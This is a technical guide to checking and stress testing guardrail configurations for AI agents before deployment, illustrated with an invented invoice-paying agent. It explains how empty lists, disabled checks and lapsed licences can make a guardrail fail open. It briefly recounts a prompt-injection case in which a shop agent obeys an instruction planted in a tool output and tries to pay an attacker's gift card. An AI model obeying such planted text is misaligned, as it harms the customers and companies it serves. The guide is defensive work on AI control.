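# Checking and stress testing guardrail configurations before deployment

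## What a guardrail configuration is and what can be checked before deployment

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it send messages, change database records, run commands or move money. Guardrails are the controls between the model and those tools that stop some of its actions. Most guardrails are general-purpose software, and what they stop in a particular company depends on the settings and rules that the company writes, which make up the guardrail configuration. The configuration determines which of the agent's actions go ahead, which wait for a person and which the system refuses. Checking a configuration before deployment means finding out what it would actually allow while mistakes in it can't yet do harm.

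Checking matters most when an action can't be undone. A bank transfer can sometimes be reversed before the recipient withdraws the money, but a committed transaction on a public ledger is final. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works on agents that transact on such ledgers, concludes that thorough validation and simulation have to come before execution.

### From a proposed action to an enforced decision

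The model can act on the bank account only by outputting a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `pay(recipient="vendor_07", amount=180)`. The surrounding software intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and passes it to a policy engine, the program that reads the configuration and decides on each proposed action.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, divide this work between two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts the tool call, and a policy decision point evaluates it and returns one of four decisions: allow, deny, require approval, or transform, which means altering the call before it runs. The enforcement point then carries out the decision, removes secrets from the tool's output and logs the outcome. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar arrangement as a service. According to AWS's *Policy in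 Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the policy engine attaches to a gateway that evaluates every agent request before the agent can access a tool. The rules are kept outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without modifying the agent.

The configuration is often more than one file. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) has three possible outcomes (allow, prompt a person, deny) and assembles its policy from five layers: hard safety checks, restrictions for the current run, rules from the user or host, presets, and the defaults of each tool. Reviewing only the user's rules therefore leaves the other four layers unchecked.

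To decide well, the engine needs facts that do not come from the model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that obeys an instruction an attacker has planted in a tool output, and tries to bill a price difference to the attacker's gift card. The paper's engine treats the call as untrusted data and looks up the order, the account and the customer's confirmation in the shop's own records. The card is not on the account and the customer has confirmed nothing, so the engine refuses the call, and would do so even if the agent claimed that the customer had agreed.

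Some rules also depend on earlier calls. To enforce a daily spending limit, for example, an engine must track how much has already been spent that day. The engine in *Sapien* (2026) therefore has one operation that checks a proposed call and another that records the completed call and updates the engine's state.

### The settings that matter most

An allow-list specifies the only recipients, tools or addresses that an agent may use. A deny-list specifies those it may not use and allows all others. If an administrator forgets to add a vendor to an allow-list, the vendor's invoice goes unpaid and somebody soon complains, whereas a payment to a fraudster missing from a deny-list goes through and there may be no complaint for months.

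Neither list covers everything, so the engine also needs a default decision, the result it returns when no rule matches an action. In Cedar, the policy language behind Amazon's service, the default is to deny. AWS gives the example of a rule that lets a refund agent process refunds below $500. If that is the only rule, a $600 refund matches nothing, so the engine denies it. In Cedar, any matching prohibition also overrides any number of permissions.

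Other products let the user choose the default. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for that company's agent software, describes three lists of patterns, which the program checks in the order deny, allow, ask. If a call matches none of them, the "safety mode" set in the configuration determines what happens. Suppose the agent proposes `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a directory and everything in it, and no rule covers it. The program asks the user in strict and balanced modes, refuses in restricted mode, and runs the command in autonomous mode.

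An approval threshold is the level above which an action waits for a person. In payments the level is usually an amount of money. Sigdel and Baral generalize it to a risk score,

R(call) = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(arguments) + w_c · r(context),

where each r rates one aspect of the call and each w is a weight that the operator chooses. The engine asks for approval when R reaches a threshold τ. An approval step does not guarantee that a human being looks at anything, however. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the system pauses before a sensitive tool runs and resumes after explicit approval, or after automatic approval if someone has configured it that way.

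Simulation means computing an action's effects without carrying it out, so the engine can check them first. For a payment, the effects might be the account the money would reach, the fee, and the balance left afterwards. A call's arguments show what the agent asked for, which may differ from what would happen.

When a check is missing, broken or unavailable, a guardrail fails open if it permits the action and fails closed if it refuses. These terms predate AI agents. According to a security guide for network gateways reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015), a device that fails open may let outside information in or release information without authorization, whereas after a secure failure the device denies all traffic.

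Failing closed can be difficult because missing data can look like a harmless answer. For example, a rule might permit payment if the vendor is *not* under a fraud alert. If the alert database is down and the engine reads "no data" as "no alert", it will permit the payment without knowing whether there is an alert. Sankar and colleagues guard against this by distinguishing an error from "false", and their engine admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error. An engine that denies by default can still fail open, because the default decision applies when all the checks work and no rule matches.

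### An agent that pays invoices

A single invented example will serve throughout. A company gives an agent access to an account holding $100,000 and has it pay suppliers' invoices. Somebody drafts this configuration:

```yaml
# Draft
recipient_allow_list: []
simulation: off
max_per_payment_usd: 500
human_approval_above_usd: 1000
max_payments_per_hour: 60
max_per_day_usd: none
```

After a review, the company replaces it with this one:

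```yaml
# Corrected
recipient_allow_list: [vendor_01, ..., vendor_12]   # 12 vendors
simulation: on
max_per_payment_usd: 500
human_approval_above_usd: 200
max_payments_per_hour: 60
max_per_day_usd: 2000
```

The cap on a single payment and the hourly rate stay the same. The draft is dangerous because its settings can combine to permit far more than a reader would expect from any single line. A reviewer needs to compare each configuration's permitted set, which is all the actions it allows. A person can work out by hand that the corrected version allows payments of up to $500 to any of 12 vendors, with a human decision on those above $200, until the day's total reaches $2,000. Real configurations have hundreds of interacting rules, so nobody works out their permitted sets by hand.

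### Three questions about a configuration

The practice of checking such rules grew out of work on firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a company's network and the outside. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 corporate rule sets for 12 well-known errors and found nine of the 12 in more than half of the sets. Almost 80 percent of the sets allowed any kind of service in from outside. The exact rates should be read with some caution, because the sample was small, it came from organizations that had paid for an audit, and Wool led the development of a commercial firewall analyzer. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), a much larger follow-up with products from two vendors, confirmed the main observations. In 2009 the US standards agency NIST also began work on its *Access Control Policy Tool*, which covers access rules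 more generally and lets a user write a policy, check its properties and generate tests. Cloud providers now apply rules of the same kind to agents. AWS, for example, describes a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it.

*Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), a NIST guide, separates the policy an organization intends from the formal model of that policy and from the software that implements it. A similar division works for agents. One can check whether the configuration file is well formed, whether it expresses what its owner intends, and whether the running system obeys it. Passing one of these checks is not evidence of passing the others.

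**Is the file well formed?** A parser or schema validator checks this automatically, usually when the program loads the file. Docker's agent software accepts exactly four values for its safety mode, and any other value makes loading fail with an error that names the field. In the invoice example, such a validator would reject `max_per_payment_usd: five hundred` but accept both the draft and the corrected version.

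Sigdel and Baral measured how many violations can be prevented by checking form alone, though they checked the form of tool calls, not of configuration files. They replayed recorded sequences of calls against simulated tools, with no live model, and corrupted a fifth of the eligible calls with unsafe or invalid content. Checking only the types and permitted values of the arguments prevented none of the violations, and adding rules about which tools the caller could use still prevented none. Adding limits on the content of arguments and on call budgets raised prevention to 59.7 percent, and adding approvals and redaction raised it to 68.1 percent. A correctly typed call can still delete the wrong directory, but the zero for type checking is a little suspicious. Some of the corrupted calls contained wrongly typed arguments that such a check ought to catch, so the zero may partly reflect how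 the benchmark counts violations.

**Does it express what its owner intends?** Hu and colleagues define a vulnerability as a condition under which the rules, R, produce a different decision from the correct policy, P. If R grants access in more cases than P, the result is unauthorized access. If R grants it in fewer cases, legitimate users lose some or all of their service. A rule set can do both. In the invoice example, it might allow a payment to a stranger and block one to the electricity company.

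Several kinds of check help test whether a configuration matches its owner's intent. Configuration validation checks the settings for errors and dangerous combinations before they take effect. Formal proof either establishes that a stated property holds for every possible request or produces a counterexample, a specific action that breaks the property. Simulating sample actions shows what the permitted ones would do. All of these checks require someone to write down the intent first, for instance as "no money goes to anyone who is not a vendor", and the written version may not match what the owner meant.

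Sankar and colleagues turned the written policies of three customer-service domains into 45 formal rules, which they reviewed and corrected by hand. Two of the rules came out stricter than the original text. Of the 1,702 calls the engine stopped in the experiments, 164 broke no rules other than those two. Sankar and colleagues knew about the difference and counted these calls separately. A company that did not know would have had no reason to suspect that its guardrail was enforcing something nobody had asked for. As Sankar and colleagues point out, the guarantee they prove is relative to the reviewed specification.

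Generic checks have the opposite weakness, since whoever writes them has to guess what an owner probably wants. txfence's *Config Validation* documents a checker for blockchain payment policies, with fields much like those in the invoice example. The checker warns when the approval threshold is lower than the cap on a single transaction, on the grounds that every transaction will then need approval. A similar check would flag the corrected invoice configuration, where the threshold is $200 and the cap is $500. But the company wants a person to review payments above $200, and those of $200 or less still go through without approval. Only the owner can say whether such a setting is a mistake, so the warning is a reason to ask them.

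Reading the rules can't show whether the running system enforces them, because the decision and its enforcement are separate steps. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings that accept the value `LOG_ONLY`, one on each policy and one on the policy engine as a whole. On a single policy, the value lets an operator see what a new rule would have done to real traffic while the other rules remain in force. On the engine, it makes the gateway ignore every decision, including refusals from policies marked `ACTIVE`. A system can therefore block nothing even if a line-by-line review or a formal proof finds no fault in its policies.

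Enforcement can also be in the wrong place. Docker's software applies its permissions on the client side, and its documentation warns users not to rely on them as a security boundary against an untrusted agent. The proof by Sankar and colleagues assumes that every consequential tool call passes through their engine and that the engine's information about the outside world is accurate. A configuration file cannot establish either assumption.

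To find out, testers have to run the configured system. The simplest method is a probe, a harmless test action that shows whether a restriction is in force. For example, the invoice company could have the agent try to pay one cent to another of the company's own accounts that is not on the vendor list, and confirm that the payment fails. A stress test goes further and runs the system on boundary cases, faults and hostile inputs. Both methods test the real system, but only in the cases testers choose. Hu and colleagues give an example of a single requirement about who may read what. With three user values, two actions, five resource values and two decisions, it produces 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 60 test cases. Verification can involve hundreds of requirements with tens of variables each, which is far too many combinations to run, so testers need a method for choosing among them.

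## How empty lists and disabled checks combine into a permissive policy

A reader can find some dangerous combinations of settings without running the engine, because they follow from how policy engines combine their checks. A typical engine permits an action only if it passes every check. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) specifies such an engine for agents that spend cryptocurrency. Its eight checks cover the size of a payment, the time of day, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the method called, whether the agent has paid before, the balance left afterwards and the running budgets. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner for review unless another policy permits it. Wang leaves measurements of how many attacks the engine stops to a later report, so *AESP* is useful here mainly as an exact description of the logic.

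### Why switching off a check never makes a policy stricter

Write *a* for a proposed action and C₁, …, Cₙ for the checks, each of which is either true or false of *a*. The engine's rule is

permit(a) = C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(a),

where ∧ means "and". If an administrator switches off check k, Cₖ becomes true of every action. Any action that passed all n checks before still passes the other n − 1, so the permitted set loses nothing. It gains the actions that check k alone was stopping.

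Now suppose the administrator switches off checks j and k together. This permits the actions that only j was stopping and those that only k was stopping. It also permits the actions that failed both checks but passed all the others, which would have stayed blocked if only one of the two had been switched off.

In the invoice example, the allow-list in the corrected configuration stops a $400 payment to a stranger. If the list is empty and the engine skips that check, the payment still exceeds the $200 approval threshold, so it waits for a person. If the list is intact but the threshold is $1,000, the list stops the payment. With both changes, the payment goes through without anyone reviewing it. A reviewer who tried each change separately would have seen the payment stopped both times, and could reasonably have called each setting tolerable. In an engine with eight checks, there are eight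 ways to disable one check, 28 ways to disable two, and 256 possible combinations of on and off.

Approval adds a third outcome, but the argument still holds if the engine ranks the outcomes from lowest to highest as refusal, review and permission, and returns the lowest result from any check. Removing a check can then only raise that result or leave it unchanged.

This argument holds only for a single action with the spending counters fixed. Over a whole day, an extra payment can use up budget that a genuine invoice needed, so a looser configuration may block a payment that a stricter one would have allowed. The argument also applies only to checks that restrict actions. In a policy language such as Cedar, where permissions come from explicit rules, deleting a permission tightens the policy. Even in AESP, the effect depends on what is deleted. Deleting a currency's limit tightens the policy,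 because payments in a currency with no limit do not pass, whereas deleting the last address from the allow-list loosens it.

### What an empty list means

An administrator doesn't need to switch off a check to make it true of everything. Zellic's *Empty allowed_publishers array allows every address to publish*, a note from a security review of the Initia blockchain, reproduces a check that does this by itself. In simplified form it is

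`is_empty(list) OR contains(list, address)`

When the list is empty, the first half makes the check true for every address. The reviewers thought this was probably intended, but called it "unintuitive" and "possibly dangerous".

Under this rule, if the invoice company removes its 12 vendors one at a time, the first 11 removals each tighten the policy, but the twelfth opens it to everyone. An administrator who clears a list to cut off all access therefore grants access to everyone. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) records this kind of flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can reach through chat programs. One of its chat integrations treated a deliberately emptied list as one that had never been set, which could silently undo an intended ban on everyone.

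The rule has been around for some time and also applies outside agents. Oracle's *Class AllowRule* describes a load balancer (a device that distributes web traffic among servers) that allows all traffic if it has no access rules. Once an administrator adds an access rule, the load balancer denies any traffic that doesn't match.

Products differ in how they treat an empty setting. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a framework for checking recorded agent runs against rules before release, and it treats an empty list of allowed tools much as AESP treats an empty list of addresses. The other products compared here control blockchain transactions: an allow-list for contracts (Chainlink's *AllowPolicy*), a wallet that agents can use (Ekubo's *Signing policies*), a service that provides wallets to applications (Privy's *Overview*), and a software library for agent wallets (kova's *Policy Engine*).

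| Product | What is empty or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's AESP | List of addresses, blockchains or methods | Skips that check and applies the others |
| Gupta's AgentTrustCI | List of allowed tools | Skips that check, but still applies the deny-list |
| Chainlink's AllowPolicy | List of addresses | Refuses every transaction |
| Ekubo's wallet | All rules in the policy | Sends every transaction to the owner |
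| Ekubo's wallet | One field within a rule | Lets the rule match any value of that field |
| Privy's wallets | All rules in the policy | Refuses every request |
| kova's engine | All rules in the engine | Refuses to start |
| kova's allow-list rule | Both the allow-list and the deny-list | Permits any recipient |

A reviewer who knows one of these products can easily misread a configuration written for another. The line `recipient_allow_list: []` means "pay nobody" under Chainlink's rule and "pay anybody" under AESP's. Both meanings can also occur within one product. In the Ekubo wallet, an empty policy is restrictive, but a rule that allows transfers and omits the destination allows them to any destination.

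For Privy, the refusal in the table is an inference from its general rule. Once a wallet has a policy, the engine denies any request that no rule matches, and with no rules, nothing can match. According to Privy's older documentation, *Policy engine*, new wallets start without a policy (a "null" policy), so no rules apply and the service allows all requests. Under these two descriptions, deleting every rule from a policy blocks all requests, while detaching the policy from the wallet allows them all, though the two may look like the same clean-up. The older design also let users choose the default decision, so a policy with no rules and a default of `ALLOW` would have permitted everything. Since the permissive rule for a wallet without a policy comes from the older pages, a company that uses Privy should check it on an empty test wallet.

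kova's refusal to start is a sensible precaution, and its documentation explains that an engine with no rules would allow every transaction. But the check only counts the rules. An engine with a single rule, say a limit of five transactions a minute, would start normally and permit payments of any size to anyone.

Two parts of the same program can even treat an empty list differently. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, attributes another OpenClaw flaw to such a mismatch. The integration for Synology's chat program used allow-list mode by default, but a helper function elsewhere treated an empty list of users as permission for everyone. If someone installed the integration and hadn't yet named any users, the allow-list was in force but let strangers' messages through to the agent.

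### Overlapping policies, unreachable approvals and lapsed licences

So far there has been only one policy. AESP lets an agent have several, and approves an action if any of them permits it:

permit(a) = π₁(a) ∨ π₂(a) ∨ … ∨ πₘ(a),

where each π is a complete policy with its own eight checks and ∨ means "or". Every policy that someone adds can enlarge the permitted set and none can reduce it. Suppose the invoice company installs its corrected configuration in an engine like this but forgets to delete the draft. Everything the corrected version permits, the draft permits too. The result is exactly the draft's permitted set, and the new allow-list protects nothing.

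Wang chose this rule so that an owner can write a separate limit for each vendor, or add a temporary policy without changing the permanent one. The drawback, as Wang acknowledges, is that the most permissive matching policy decides, so the owner must avoid issuing an overly broad one. To limit this risk, AESP classifies policy changes. Clearing the address list, raising a budget or widening the agent's scope requires the owner's fingerprint or face, and adding an address requires explicit confirmation.

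That is a good idea, but the eight listed changes don't cover everything that loosens a policy. They leave out adding a second policy and clearing the list of blockchains or methods, even though the engine also skips those two checks when their lists are empty. And a policy whose address list was empty from the start has nothing to clear. An agent can't make these changes alone, because the owner must sign any policy before the engine accepts it, but the owner may sign without a specific warning.

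An approval threshold can fail in a simpler way, by being too high for any allowed payment to reach. A person reviews only payments that are above the threshold and within the cap on a single payment. If the threshold equals or exceeds the cap, nobody reviews any payments. In kova, the engine applies the spending limit first and denies larger transactions, so they never reach the approval step. The documentation recommends a cap of 10 SOL (SOL is the currency of the Solana blockchain) with approval above 1 SOL. But the longest example on the same page, a policy named "production-agent", caps each transaction at 5 SOL and requires approval above 10 SOL, so it would never trigger an approval request.

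The example still has a daily limit and only two permitted recipients, so it isn't reckless. But a manager who sees `requireApproval` in the file may well believe that a person is checking the larger payments. The txfence warning about a threshold below the cap can mislead people here, because approval only has an effect when the threshold is below the cap, which is also the arrangement kova recommends.

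Thresholds are also easy to set in the wrong direction. UiPath's *Out-of-the-box guardrails* describes a higher detection threshold for the personal data detector in its agent software as "stricter", meaning that it produces fewer false alarms. An administrator who wants a stricter guardrail might raise the threshold and let more personal data through.

The same page describes how a guardrail can stop running without anyone editing the configuration. UiPath's ready-made guardrails require certain licences. If an organization has configured them and later loses the entitlement, its agents skip the guardrails, and their runs don't fail. In the notation above, losing the licence makes the check true of everything. The settings may still be just as the reviewer approved them, so a second review would reveal the problem only if it also covered licences.

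### How fast the draft could empty the account

Assume that the engine running the draft invoice configuration follows AESP's rule and skips the recipient check because the list is empty. (Under Chainlink's rule the same file would pay nobody, and the company would find out on the first day.)

No payment can exceed $500, so none reaches the $1,000 approval threshold. The agent can pay anyone $500 without review, up to 60 times an hour and with no daily limit, and the account holds $100,000:

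100,000 ÷ 500 = 200 payments

200 ÷ 60 per hour = 3⅓ hours, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

That assumes an even pace of one payment a minute. If the engine lets the agent make all 60 of an hour's payments at once, the money runs out just after the fourth hour begins. Either way, an attack that begins at 8 p.m. is over before midnight.

Changing one setting at a time shows what each contributes. The times below again assume at most one payment a minute and no payments that need human approval.

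| Configuration | Largest payment without review | Time to empty the account | Possible recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | $500 | 3 h 20 min | Anyone |
| Draft with the 12-vendor list | $500 | 3 h 20 min | 12 vendors |
| Draft with approval above $200 | $200 | 8 h 20 min | Anyone |
| Draft with a $2,000 daily limit | $500 | About 50 days | Anyone |
| Corrected version | $200 | About 50 days | 12 vendors |

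Lowering the approval threshold gives limited protection because the agent can split a large payment into small ones. Five hundred payments of $200 empty the account by the next morning, and each is within the rules. Wang's planned test set for AESP includes about 50 cases of this general kind, where every request passes all eight checks but the sequence causes harm. The daily limit slows the loss far more than the other changes, but on its own it still lets the money go to strangers. The table leaves out turning on simulation because its effect depends on what the engine compares the simulated result with.

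### The most that the corrected version can lose

Under the corrected configuration, the agent can make ten payments of $200 in a day without review. If it requests larger amounts and the reviewer approves everything, it reaches the same $2,000 total with four payments of $500. The daily limit therefore holds even if the reviewer isn't paying attention, provided that approved payments count toward it and the engine refuses any payment that would exceed it.

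Let T be the number of hours between the first bad payment and the moment somebody stops the agent. If the limit covers any period of 24 hours, the loss L satisfies

L ≤ $2,000 × (⌊T ÷ 24⌋ + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the account balance is a further ceiling. A problem that someone catches on the same day costs at most $2,000, against $100,000 under the draft. If the company only notices when it reconciles its accounts, a little under a week later, the bound is $14,000. A limit that resets at midnight is weaker, since the agent could spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

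The hourly rate limit gives the daily budget no real protection. Wang notes that an attacker can spend all that remains of an agent's daily budget within seconds of the start of its permitted hours. Here, ten payments are well within the limit of 60 an hour, so the company should expect to lose the day's $2,000 before anyone can react.

The bound also depends on every payment passing through the engine. Wang states that AESP's guarantee is void if the agent can reach the signing functions directly. The engine must also check the budget and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise, an agent that has spent $1,800 could send ten requests for $200 at the same moment. Each could be checked against the same remaining $200 and approved, bringing the day's total to $3,800. AESP prevents this by allowing no other request between the check and the reservation.

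The limit must also cover all of the agent's money. AESP keeps a separate limit for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with dollars and euros has two allowances. AESP does, however, count a sub-agent's spending against the parent agent's budget as well. Other engines may not keep a running total. Ekubo's rules can restrict the value of each transaction, but its documentation warns that these restrictions are not a cumulative spending budget. A company that translated `max_per_day_usd: 2000` into such a rule would have a cap of $2,000 per transaction and no daily limit.

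AESP differs from the calculation in one respect. When a payment would exceed the daily budget, the engine sends it to the owner, who can approve it. Wang recognizes that a person who receives many requests, for example 50 in half an hour, may start approving them without reading. The $2,000 therefore limits only what the agent can spend without approval, and the total depends on how carefully the owner keeps reviewing requests.

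Paying $2,000 to a stranger also does more damage than paying it to a vendor, because an honest vendor who receives a duplicate payment will usually refund it or credit it to the next invoice. The allow-list makes the larger part of the loss recoverable only if the 12 accounts belong to the vendors and nobody has hijacked one of them.

### Later checks can't correct the policy

Some systems add more checks after the policy has made its decision. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one built for agents that administer servers. Once the policy authorizes an action, the system issues a signed, single-use permit for that exact action. Before sending the command, a gateway compares the agent's request with the permit, marks the permit as used, obtains the necessary credentials and confirms that the authorization is still current.

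He and Yu ran 12 scripted attacks against this arrangement, and the checks worked as designed. The gateway refused requests in which the attacker had substituted a different server or parameters. When 32 identical requests arrived together, it carried out one and refused the other 31. In another test, they gave the system a deliberately permissive policy and had the agent propose taking a protected server out of service. The policy authorized the command, the system issued a permit, each later check passed, and the target carried out the command.

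The test used a mock target and a scripted agent with no language model, so it can't show how often this would happen in practice. The result still follows from the logic of the later checks, which compare the request with what the policy authorized. A harmful request matches if the policy authorized it and nobody altered it. These checks provide important protection against tampering and reuse, but they don't narrow the set of actions the policy permits.

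For the same reason, the number of checks in a system is a poor measure of its strictness. When a vendor advertises six layers of protection, it helps to ask which actions each layer would refuse even if the policy permitted them. For example, if the bank had a separate daily limit of $2,000, it would refuse the draft configuration's fifth $500 payment, while a signature check would let all 200 payments through.

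### The case for permissive defaults

There are good reasons for software to start out permissive. With Chainlink's allow-list, a newly installed system rejects every transaction until somebody adds an address. That is safe, but a developer trying out the product may mistake it for a fault and give up. Strictness can also stop important work. UiPath skips unlicensed guardrails, which keeps an organization's agents running when the missing license may be only an administrative mistake.

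Internal trials are another reason. kova's *Policy Configuration Cookbook* includes a "liberal" policy with no allow-list, for high-trust uses such as managing a company's own treasury, where speed and volume matter more than tight restrictions. It permits 100 SOL per transaction, 500 SOL a day and 30 transactions a minute. The documentation says to use it only in controlled environments with additional monitoring. The monitoring would have to be quick, because five transactions of the maximum size exhaust the daily limit, and the rate limit allows all five within a minute.

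These are good arguments for offering permissive settings, but much weaker ones for treating an empty field as permission. If a trial configuration states that it allows any recipient, a reviewer can see that choice and ask whether to keep it after the trial. If the list is empty, the reviewer can't tell whether someone left it that way on purpose or didn't finish the form. According to Privy's current documentation, a developer who wants to permit all requests of a certain type has to write an explicit "allow all" rule for it.

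Ekubo's default avoids much of the conflict between convenience and safety. A new account can submit transactions immediately, but each one waits for the owner's approval. The documentation also advises against broadening a policy just to complete a pending request, since the owner can approve that request without changing future permissions. Reviewing requests takes the owner's time, and with enough of them the owner may develop the fatigue that Wang describes. Review is therefore a reasonable default for an agent that pays a few invoices a day, but a poor one for an agent that trades every minute.

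For a trial, the invoice company can give the agent a separate account holding $500, with no overdraft. The company could then lose at most $500 under the draft configuration, however an engine interprets an empty list.

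## Automated checks that read the configuration

A person who knows the engine's rules can work out what the draft invoice configuration permits, but nobody will repeat that work each time a colleague edits the file. A validator is a program that can check the file after every edit. It reads the settings, compares them with a list of known mistakes and reports any it finds, without starting the agent or sending a payment.

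txfence, the blockchain payment library whose warning about approval thresholds came up earlier, documents its validator in enough detail to follow step by step. It is a small project. Pkg Stats' *@txfence/core* lists version 0.1.2 of the main package and a repository under one developer's account. Its design is a useful illustration, but it isn't evidence of what most companies do.

### From parsing to expiry dates

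A validator begins by parsing the file into named fields and values. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that does this for nine configuration formats used with MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools). The scanner can then check the fields for overly broad file access, missing authentication and similar faults. Two general code scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, do not interpret the structure of these files.

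Parsing can change what a setting means. The draft contains the line `simulation: off`. Version 1.1 of the YAML format reads `off` as false, but version 1.2 reads it as ordinary text, and many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true. The line `skip_approval: off` could therefore cause approvals to be skipped. A type check prevents this by accepting only the boolean values true and false and rejecting text.

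Misspelled field names are more dangerous than wrong types, because many programs ignore unknown fields. If somebody types `max_per_day_usd` as `max_per_day_us`, such a program starts normally with no daily limit. OpenClaw, the open-source chat agent, refuses to start its gateway if the configuration contains an unknown key. Hoop's *config file*, the documentation for a product with its own guardrail engine, explains that a mistyped key should stop the program from starting instead of silently disabling a control. Rejecting unknown fields doesn't catch a deleted line, so the schema also has to mark the field as required.

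Other checks test whether a value is within an allowed range. For example, txfence reports an error if the time allowed for a human decision is under one second. Its own sample policy allows 30 seconds, which passes, but a reviewer who is away from their desk will miss the deadline. Since txfence cancels a payment when the time runs out, a limit that is too short delays payments but doesn't lose money.

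Mistakes about units can be far more expensive. Blockchain software usually stores an amount as a whole number of the token's smallest unit. USDC, a token worth about one dollar, has six decimals, so $500 is 500 × 10⁶ units. Ether has 18 decimals. A developer who assumes 18 for USDC as well will write the cap as 500 × 10¹⁸ units, and the real cap is then

(500 × 10¹⁸) ÷ 10⁶ = 500 × 10¹² dollars,

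or $500 trillion. The number is a valid integer, so an ordinary type check accepts it. txfence compares the stated decimals with the usual ones for four well-known tokens and warns that this particular mistake authorizes a trillion times the intended amount.

It would not catch every confusion of this kind. The sample policy in txfence's *Core Concepts* sets a USDC spending cap of 1000, with six decimals. The same page writes a transfer of 0.1 ether in smallest units. If the cap is also in smallest units, it is a tenth of a cent. If it is in whole dollars, the two examples use different conventions. The documented checks would accept the cap under either reading.

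Some checks depend on the date. An entry in txfence's contract list can have an expiry time, and the validator warns about expired entries because the engine will reject them. An unchanged file can therefore pass one day and produce a warning later.

### Relations between fields

Values in a configuration can conflict even when each is reasonable by itself. In the documentation for Fairvisor, which enforces rate limits, the validator rejects a policy with a steady rate of 10 and a burst of 5 because the burst must be at least as large as the rate. Fordefi's *Rule Validation* describes warnings about transaction rules that can never match anything. Such a rule leads its owner to believe that a type of transaction is protected when it isn't.

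In txfence, the most important combination of settings is an empty list of allowed contracts with `requireSimulation: false`. The validator flags the pair as a "very permissive policy" but lists no warning for either setting alone. This fits the earlier point that disabling two checks can let through actions that either check would have stopped.

The warning is still not fully explained. According to *Core Concepts*, the engine rejects swaps and contract calls to addresses that aren't on the list, so an empty list would block all of them. The list doesn't apply to plain transfers, and none of the six documented policy checks covers who receives one. The invoice company could enter all 12 vendors' addresses, require simulation, and avoid the warning, and its agent could still transfer money to anyone.

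txfence's validator has no documented warning for an approval threshold set above the transaction cap. Its sample policy requires approval from 10,000 upward but caps each transaction at 1,000 in the same units, so the approval step is unreachable, as it is in kova's longest example.

### Errors, warnings and exit codes

txfence classifies the empty list with simulation not required as a warning, not an error. Its errors are settings that will make the policy fail when it runs, and its warnings are settings that will make it behave unexpectedly. Three of the five errors (no permitted blockchains, a fee margin that every simulated transaction fails, and an approval window under a second) produce an agent that can do little or nothing. The cap that is a trillion times too high is only a warning.

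This ranking makes sense to a developer who wants the program to work, but it is nearly backwards for a guardrail, because permissive mistakes are the ones that go unnoticed.

The label matters because it determines the exit code, the number a command returns when it finishes. Automated release pipelines treat zero as success and anything else as failure. The command `txfence check-policy` exits with 1 on errors, but it prints warnings and continues. The sample script in the documentation does the same. txfence's *Security Model* says the library doesn't protect against this combination, and advises users to run the validator and a stress test before every deployment. If a team runs the validator with the sample script, the permissive policy still goes live, and the warning appears in the log of a job marked as successful.

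In the invoice example, the exit code doesn't distinguish the draft configuration from the corrected one. Suppose the company translates both into txfence's fields and makes no other mistakes. The draft passes with one warning, for the empty list with simulation off. The corrected version also passes with one warning, the threshold warning described earlier.

Treating every warning as an error would block both, so the company needs to decide rule by rule. txfence labels each warning high, medium or low. A company could write a script that stops on the high ones, after confirming which label this combination gets. rbacx, a checker for access policies, has a built-in strict option that makes it exit with a failure code when it finds questionable rules. cops, another small project, returns 10 for warnings and 30 for failures, so a pipeline can handle them differently. In Fordefi, warnings never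 stop a user from saving a rule.

Severity labels also mean different things in different products. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) covers 10 tools that check settings for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Of these, Checkov has three severity levels, from low to high. KICS adds "info" at the bottom, and Trivy adds "critical" at the top. A company that sets its pipeline to stop on "high" should check what each tool puts in that category.

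### Requirements written by the organization

txfence's checks are built in. OpenClaw lets an organization write its own. As OpenClaw's *Policy* explains, an administrator lists requirements in a separate file, for example that the gateway must have an explicit rate limit, and a command compares them with the agent's settings. Despite its name, this policy file doesn't decide on tool calls. It only sets out what the configuration must contain.

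OpenClaw's handling of missing information is a good model. If the setting for sandboxing (running the agent's commands in an isolated environment) is absent, the check counts sandboxing as off, which is the default when the agent runs, so a requirement for sandboxing fails on a fresh installation. If the settings for approving commands are readable but omit the security mode, the check assumes "full", the value the agent would use. If it can't read those settings, it reports them as unobservable and doesn't count them as a pass. OpenClaw's *Policy rule reference* adds that when an organization requires a deny-list, an empty one covers nothing, and that denying the `write` tool doesn't deny `apply_patch`.

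The weak point is the list of requirements. Every rule in it is optional, and a check runs only if its rule is present, so an organization that writes one rule can get a clean result after one check. OpenClaw's output includes the number of checks that ran, which was five in one documented clean result and 30 in another. A reviewer should read that number along with the word "ok".

OpenClaw can also compare a requirements file with an approved baseline. According to OpenClaw's *Run and configure policy checks*, allow-lists must stay the same or become narrower, and deny-lists must stay the same or become broader. Applying this rule to guardrail settings without knowing how the engine treats empty lists would be a mistake. An empty list is a subset of every list, so the comparison would classify the draft's `[]` as narrower than the list of 12 vendors, even if the engine treats an empty list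 as allowing every vendor.

### Six rules for the invoice agent

The invoice company could write a short validator of its own:

```text
R1  error    if recipient_allow_list is missing or empty
R2  error    if simulation is not on
R3  error    if max_per_day_usd is missing or not a number
R4  error    if human_approval_above_usd >= max_per_payment_usd
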